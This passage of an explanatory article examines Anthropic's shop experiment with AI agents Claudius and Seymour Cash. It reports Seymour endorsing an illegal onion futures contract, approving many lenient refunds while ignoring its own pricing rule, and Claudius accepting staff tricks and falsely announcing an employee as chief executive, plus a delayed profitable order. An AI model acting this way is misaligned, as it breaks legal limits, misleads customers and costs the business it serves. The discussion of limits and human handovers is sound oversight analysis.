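
#### A manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the amount of store credit, and these can cost more than discounts. For example, if 100 discounts of $10 fell to 20, the shop would save $800, but if refunds of $50 rose from 10 to 30 over the same period, they would cost an extra $1,000, leaving the shop $200 worse off.

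Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It had written the rule "No pricing under 50% margin" itself. A rule in a message works only if the agent applies it, whereas checkout software could block a sale below cost. Anthropic concludes that Seymour may have made things worse, and notes that both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

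#### The onion contract

An engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, for a total of $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference. The shop would pay the customer $60 if the price rose to $0.80 a pound, and the customer would pay the shop $60 if it fell to $0.50.

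This is a bet on the price of onions, and a 1958 US law specifically bans such contracts. Neither agent noticed until another employee told them about the law, and Seymour then cancelled the plan.

The request was illegal, but the law against it was not in the agents' tools or instructions. Many human shopkeepers would have missed it too, though they might have been warier of an unfamiliar financial contract and asked someone before agreeing.

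Claudius also accepted unsupported claims from customers. During a vote on a name for the new boss, one employee claimed that an entire part of the company had chosen "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive.

Many of the Anthropic staff who used the shop were trying to trick the agent, so it probably faced far more odd requests than an ordinary shop would. The account is still unusually useful because it follows one agent over months and includes the requests it handled well. For example, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

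### Which mistakes a simple limit would catch

The table classifies the main cases by the type of request, what went wrong, and whether a simple rule in the software would have helped.

| Request | Type | Fault | Would a simple limit have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 cups of water | More than the restaurant could supply | Probably none, since an employee took over | Yes, a maximum number of cups |
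| One sweet tea, recorded as nine | Ordinary | Not checking | No, because nine is a possible order |
| Nuggets that kept being added | Ordinary | Ignoring the customers' objections | Partly, through a maximum total |
| A tungsten cube | Unusual but possible | Accepting without checking the cost | Yes, a block on selling below cost |
| Irn-Bru for $100 | Unusual but possible | Putting off a profitable order | No |
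| Onions at a fixed price | Forbidden by law | Accepting without checking the law | Only if every new type of contract needed a person's approval |

Software with an order limit also needs a sensible way to handle orders that exceed it. Changing an order for 18,000 cups to a maximum of 50 without telling the customer would be a silent correction. Refusing every order over 50 would turn away an office that really wanted 60 tacos. Passing the order to an employee avoids both problems.

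Such handovers need not take much staff time. Bojangles takes about a million orders a week at nearly 500 restaurants. If one order in 1,000 exceeded the limit, each restaurant would have about two extra handovers a week. An online travel agent with no staff on duty would have to pay someone to be available, so it might reasonably have the assistant ask the customer first.

A person is most useful as a check when they know something the agent doesn't. The employee who stopped the onion contract knew about the law, but Seymour had no such advantage over Claudius. Even a person may see too little to help. In the first phase, people supplied every tungsten cube that Claudius ordered, and the shop lost money on them. Andon Labs may have let this happen for the sake of the experiment, but a buyer at an ordinary company might also approve an order for cubes without seeing the price the agent had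 already promised the customer.

Limits and handovers mostly stop an agent from accepting too much. They do little in cases like the Irn-Bru one, where the agent was too slow to accept. Refused sales don't show up as losses in the accounts, so a company would have to read the conversations in which its assistant turned customers away to find out how many reasonable requests it was missing.
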